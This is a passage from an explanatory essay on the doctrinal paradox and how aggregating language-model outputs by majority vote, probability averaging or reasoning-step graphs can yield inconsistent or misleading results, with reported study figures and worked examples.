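Voting on the conditions is much better when the baker really is liable, but slightly worse than voting on the verdict when the baker is not, partly because a judge who gets both conditions wrong can still reach the right verdict. *The doctrinal paradox* (2018) points out that no rule can be called best until we have chosen a model of how the judges decide and a measure of success. A court that considers it much worse to hold an innocent baker liable than to let a guilty one go might choose to vote on the verdict.

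In *The One and the Many* (1993), Kornhauser and Sager suggest that judges who face the paradox should discuss such consequences and then vote on which method to use. In *The Many as One* (2004), they add that the reasons don't always matter. If two of three friends want to eat at the bistro, one for the food and one because it is close, the group should go there, even if most of them think that the choice should depend on food and that the rib restaurant has better food. Voting on the outcome suits matters of taste, but the case for voting on the conditions is stronger when each condition has a right answer.

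### Several answers from one model

Developers often ask one model the same question several times and take the most common verdict. Suppose a model answers three times whether the aunt can have lunch at the café. The first time, it finds that the entrance is level and the soup is gluten-free, and answers yes. The second time, it finds that the soup is gluten-free but there is a step at the door, and answers no. The third time, it finds that the entrance is level but the soup contains flour, and again answers no. The most common verdict is no, although the model found the entrance level in two of the three replies and the soup gluten-free in two.

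List and Pettit wrote about groups of people, so applying the paradox to repeated samples is an inference, but the arithmetic is the same for both. The combined result can therefore look like an aggregation error even though no individual reply contains one.

More samples can make the conflict more likely. If each reply has an independent 60% chance of affirming each condition, it affirms both only 36% of the time. With three replies, the two ways of voting conflict about 12% of the time. With 101 replies, they conflict about 96% of the time, because a majority almost always affirms each condition but rejects the pair. If the chance is 80% per condition, 64% of replies affirm both, and the conflict disappears as the number of replies grows. List's *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* identifies conditions under which the conflict becomes certain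 in large groups and others under which it vanishes.

Neither way of voting corrects a mistake that most of the voters share. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), a vote over more and more samples from one model settles on the model's most common answer, right or wrong. The paper also gives a formula for how much correlated votes are worth. N voters whose votes have a correlation of ρ count as

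N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 12 voters count as fewer than three.

Using different models doesn't remove the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model reached 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this doesn't show that the group "knows" the answers, to use the paper's word. If every question had four options and all 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 98.7% of them. A vote can also override a correct minority, as when the fact-checking panel outvoted a judge that had seen the conflict.

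### Probabilities that add up to more than one

Two of the three judges find a contract, two find a breach and one finds both. If we read these votes as probabilities of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, they are consistent. The contradiction appears only when the court rounds each probability to yes or no.

The average of several consistent sets of probabilities is also consistent, so averaging a panel's answers is safe as long as every member answers every question. A pipeline that sends each question to a different component to save calls loses this protection.

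*Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026), presented at ICML workshops, gives an example in which one component puts the chance of a Republican win at 0.6 and another puts the chance of a Democratic win at 0.6. Either figure is reasonable alone, but they add up to 1.2, and the total can't exceed 1.

In a larger example, four models each considered a different sector and estimated the chance that it would produce the biggest stock-market debut by a US AI start-up in 2026. The sectors were infrastructure, model labs, applications and everything else, so exactly one of them had to win. No model knew about the other three questions, and their estimates added up to 2.50 instead of 1 (0.39, 0.73, 0.67 and 0.71). Anyone who paid those prices for four tickets, each worth $1 if its sector won, would spend $2.50 to get back $1.

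To measure how common this is, Kotawala used groups of linked forecasting questions, some of them from the betting site Polymarket. A program assigned each question at random to one of four models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5.4 nano or Llama 3.3 70B. Each model's own forecasts for the whole group had already been made consistent, so any inconsistency came from mixing the models. The table covers 1,876 combinations:

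| Linked statements | What consistency requires | Inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list of rival outcomes | The probabilities add up to 1 | 94% |
| A, and not A | The two add up to 1 | 66% |
| A, B, and "A or B" | "A or B" is at least as likely as either and no more likely than their sum | 43% |
| A, B, and "A and B" | "A and B" is no more likely than either, and at least their sum minus 1 | 33% |

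These rates make the fault look more serious than it often is, because a total of 1.001 counts as inconsistent. Kotawala also measured its size, as the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest consistent ones. For n rival outcomes with a total of T, this is normally

distance = |T − 1| / √n

which gives 1.50/2 = 0.75 for the stock-market question. The average for rival outcomes was only 0.118.

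With stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 with reasoning off, 97.8% of the combinations of rival outcomes were inconsistent, but the average distance fell to 0.072. The distance was above 0.05 in 43% of them, which for four outcomes means the total was off by at least 10 percentage points.

The fault also occurs with a single model. When four separate runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 shared the questions, the average distance for rival outcomes was still 0.058.

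### Three remedies that failed and one that worked

Kotawala tried three remedies that rely on language models. One gave each component search results about its question, another told each component about the full list of outcomes, and the third handed all the probabilities to another model to repair:

| Remedy | Questions | Average distance afterwards | Still above 0.05 | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
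| Search results | 30 | 0.283 | 87% | Up to 67% |
| Full list of outcomes | 30 | 0.066 | 53% | 17% |
| Repair by another model | 100 | 0.028 | 15% | 7% |
| Repair by a program | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Search results didn't reduce the average distance, which had been 0.260 on those 30 questions without them. Better information about one sector doesn't give a component access to the other components' estimates. Repair by another model cut the average distance from 0.214 to 0.028, but it left some totals clearly wrong and worsened a few that had been nearly right.

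The program moves the probabilities to the nearest consistent set. For rival outcomes, this usually means subtracting an equal share of the excess from each. In the stock-market example, the excess of 1.50 comes to 0.375 per sector:

| | Sector 1 | Sector 2 | Sector 3 | Sector 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.39 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 2.50 |
| After subtracting 0.375 | 0.015 | 0.355 | 0.295 | 0.335 | 1.00 |
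| After dividing by 2.50 | 0.156 | 0.292 | 0.268 | 0.284 | 1.00 |

The last row shows another repair that produces a total of 1. It leaves the first sector a real chance, while subtraction almost rules it out, so requiring consistency doesn't determine what the figures should be. Subtraction is guaranteed not to increase the squared distance from the true probabilities, because it moves the figures to the nearest consistent set. Neither repair changes which sector looks most likely, so neither helps a user who only wants to know that.

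The comparison favoured the program, as Kotawala acknowledges, because the program received the rule linking the questions, while the language models had to work it out from the text. A reasoning model that could query the components and then submit its own figures produced no inconsistent totals in 200 attempts, but it needed nearly seven calls per outcome, whereas the program needs one call and about a millisecond of calculation.

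Making a model's answers consistent also improves their accuracy only a little. Kotawala compared forecasts on the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes, where lower is better. When models answered linked questions separately, the score was 0.220, and making each model's answers consistent lowered it to 0.208. Asking a model for all the linked probabilities together lowered it to 0.153. If one model can handle the whole group of questions, asking them together may be better than asking them separately and then making the answers consistent.

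The program can help only if someone has noticed that the questions are linked. A developer can state the link when a pipeline has fixed fields for "chance of a Republican win" and "chance of a Democratic win". If the two estimates appear in separate paragraphs of free text, someone first has to find them and recognise that the two outcomes can't both happen.

### Counting agreement on the reasoning steps

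A vote on final answers discards the reasoning, so it can't distinguish six replies that agree on why the baker is liable from six that agree on nothing but the verdict. Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Consensus*, count agreement on the steps as well. Their method works as follows:

1. Four small open-weight models each write three chains of thought about a question, without seeing one another's.
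2. Another model turns each chain into a graph that links every step to the premises behind it.
3. The system merges steps that mean the same thing and records how many of the 12 chains contain each one.
4. It calculates a weight for every step, and the answer with the highest weight wins.

A fact with no premises has a weight equal to the share of chains that state it. For any other step, the weight is

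weight = share of chains with the step × average weight of its premises

If different chains support a step with different sets of premises, the formula uses the set with the highest average.

Suppose the 12 chains split evenly over the baker. All 12 mention the order, so that fact has a weight of 1. The six that find the baker liable all add that the cake never arrived, which has a weight of 0.5. The other six each give one of three different excuses, so each excuse appears in two chains and has a weight of about 0.17. The weights of the two answers are then

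liable: 0.5 × (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375

not liable: 0.5 × (1 + 0.17)/2 ≈ 0.29

and the tie goes to "liable", whose supporters agree on their reasons.

The method is still subject to the doctrinal paradox. If we treat the three judges' findings as facts and their verdicts as answers, "liable" gets 1/3 × 2/3, or about 0.22. "Not liable" gets 2/3 × 1/2, or about 0.33, because the premises behind each judge's "no" have weights of 2/3 and 1/3, which average 1/2. The method therefore gives the same result as a vote on the verdict. It doesn't work out what follows from the conditions that most chains accept, though a reader could see from its graph that the majority accepted both.

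Parulekar and colleagues tested it on 1,619 questions about law, science, medicine, stories and logic:

| | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted graph | 69.4% | 65,100 |
| Majority vote | 69.0% | 15,800 |
| ReConcile (models discuss their answers) | 69.5% | 33,600 |
| Mixture-of-Agents (models build on one another's answers) | 70.3% | 31,600 |

The graph was most useful when the vote was tied, which happened on 5.3% of questions. It was right in 49.4% of those cases, compared with 40.9% for a random choice among the tied answers. That gain is enough to account for the graph's whole 0.4-point advantage over voting (0.053 × 8.6 ≈ 0.46). A developer who cares only about accuracy could save computation by voting first and building a graph only for ties.

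Agreement on steps is a better guide in some subjects than in others. On the law, science and medicine questions, where correct chains tend to cite the same rules and facts, only the graph was right in 58 cases and only the vote in 33. On stories, correct chains often used different steps, and the graph had no advantage. On logic puzzles where the right answer was "uncertain", the graph got nine answers wrong that the vote had got right, and corrected only one. There are many ways to explain why nothing follows from the premises, so chains that reach "uncertain" share fewer steps and the graph gives that answer less weight. The method could therefore encourage definite answers to questions that should be left undecided.

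Accuracy also depends on the model that extracts the steps. Replacing that model with the smaller Qwen3-8B lowered it from 69.9% to 68.3% in one run, below the 68.9% for voting. Even with the larger model, people who checked 90 extracted steps judged only 64% to be fully grounded in the original text and most of the rest to be partly grounded.

The graph most clearly helps people who want to check an answer. Eighteen students had to find the main reason for the majority answer and the point where the other side diverged. They were about equally accurate (79–82%) with the graph, the original chains with a vote count, and a debate transcript. But they took a median of 3.4 minutes per question with the graph, compared with 5.1 with the chains and vote count and 4.4 with the transcript.

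The numbers in the graph measure agreement, so a shared mistake looks like a well-supported step. In one tax question, the law covered children of the taxpayer's brother or sister. Eight of the 12 chains assumed that Alice was the taxpayer and concluded that the law didn't apply. The other four correctly saw that Alice was the daughter of Bob's brother, so the law applied with Bob as the taxpayer. The graph shows where the two groups diverged, but the reader still has to work out which was right.
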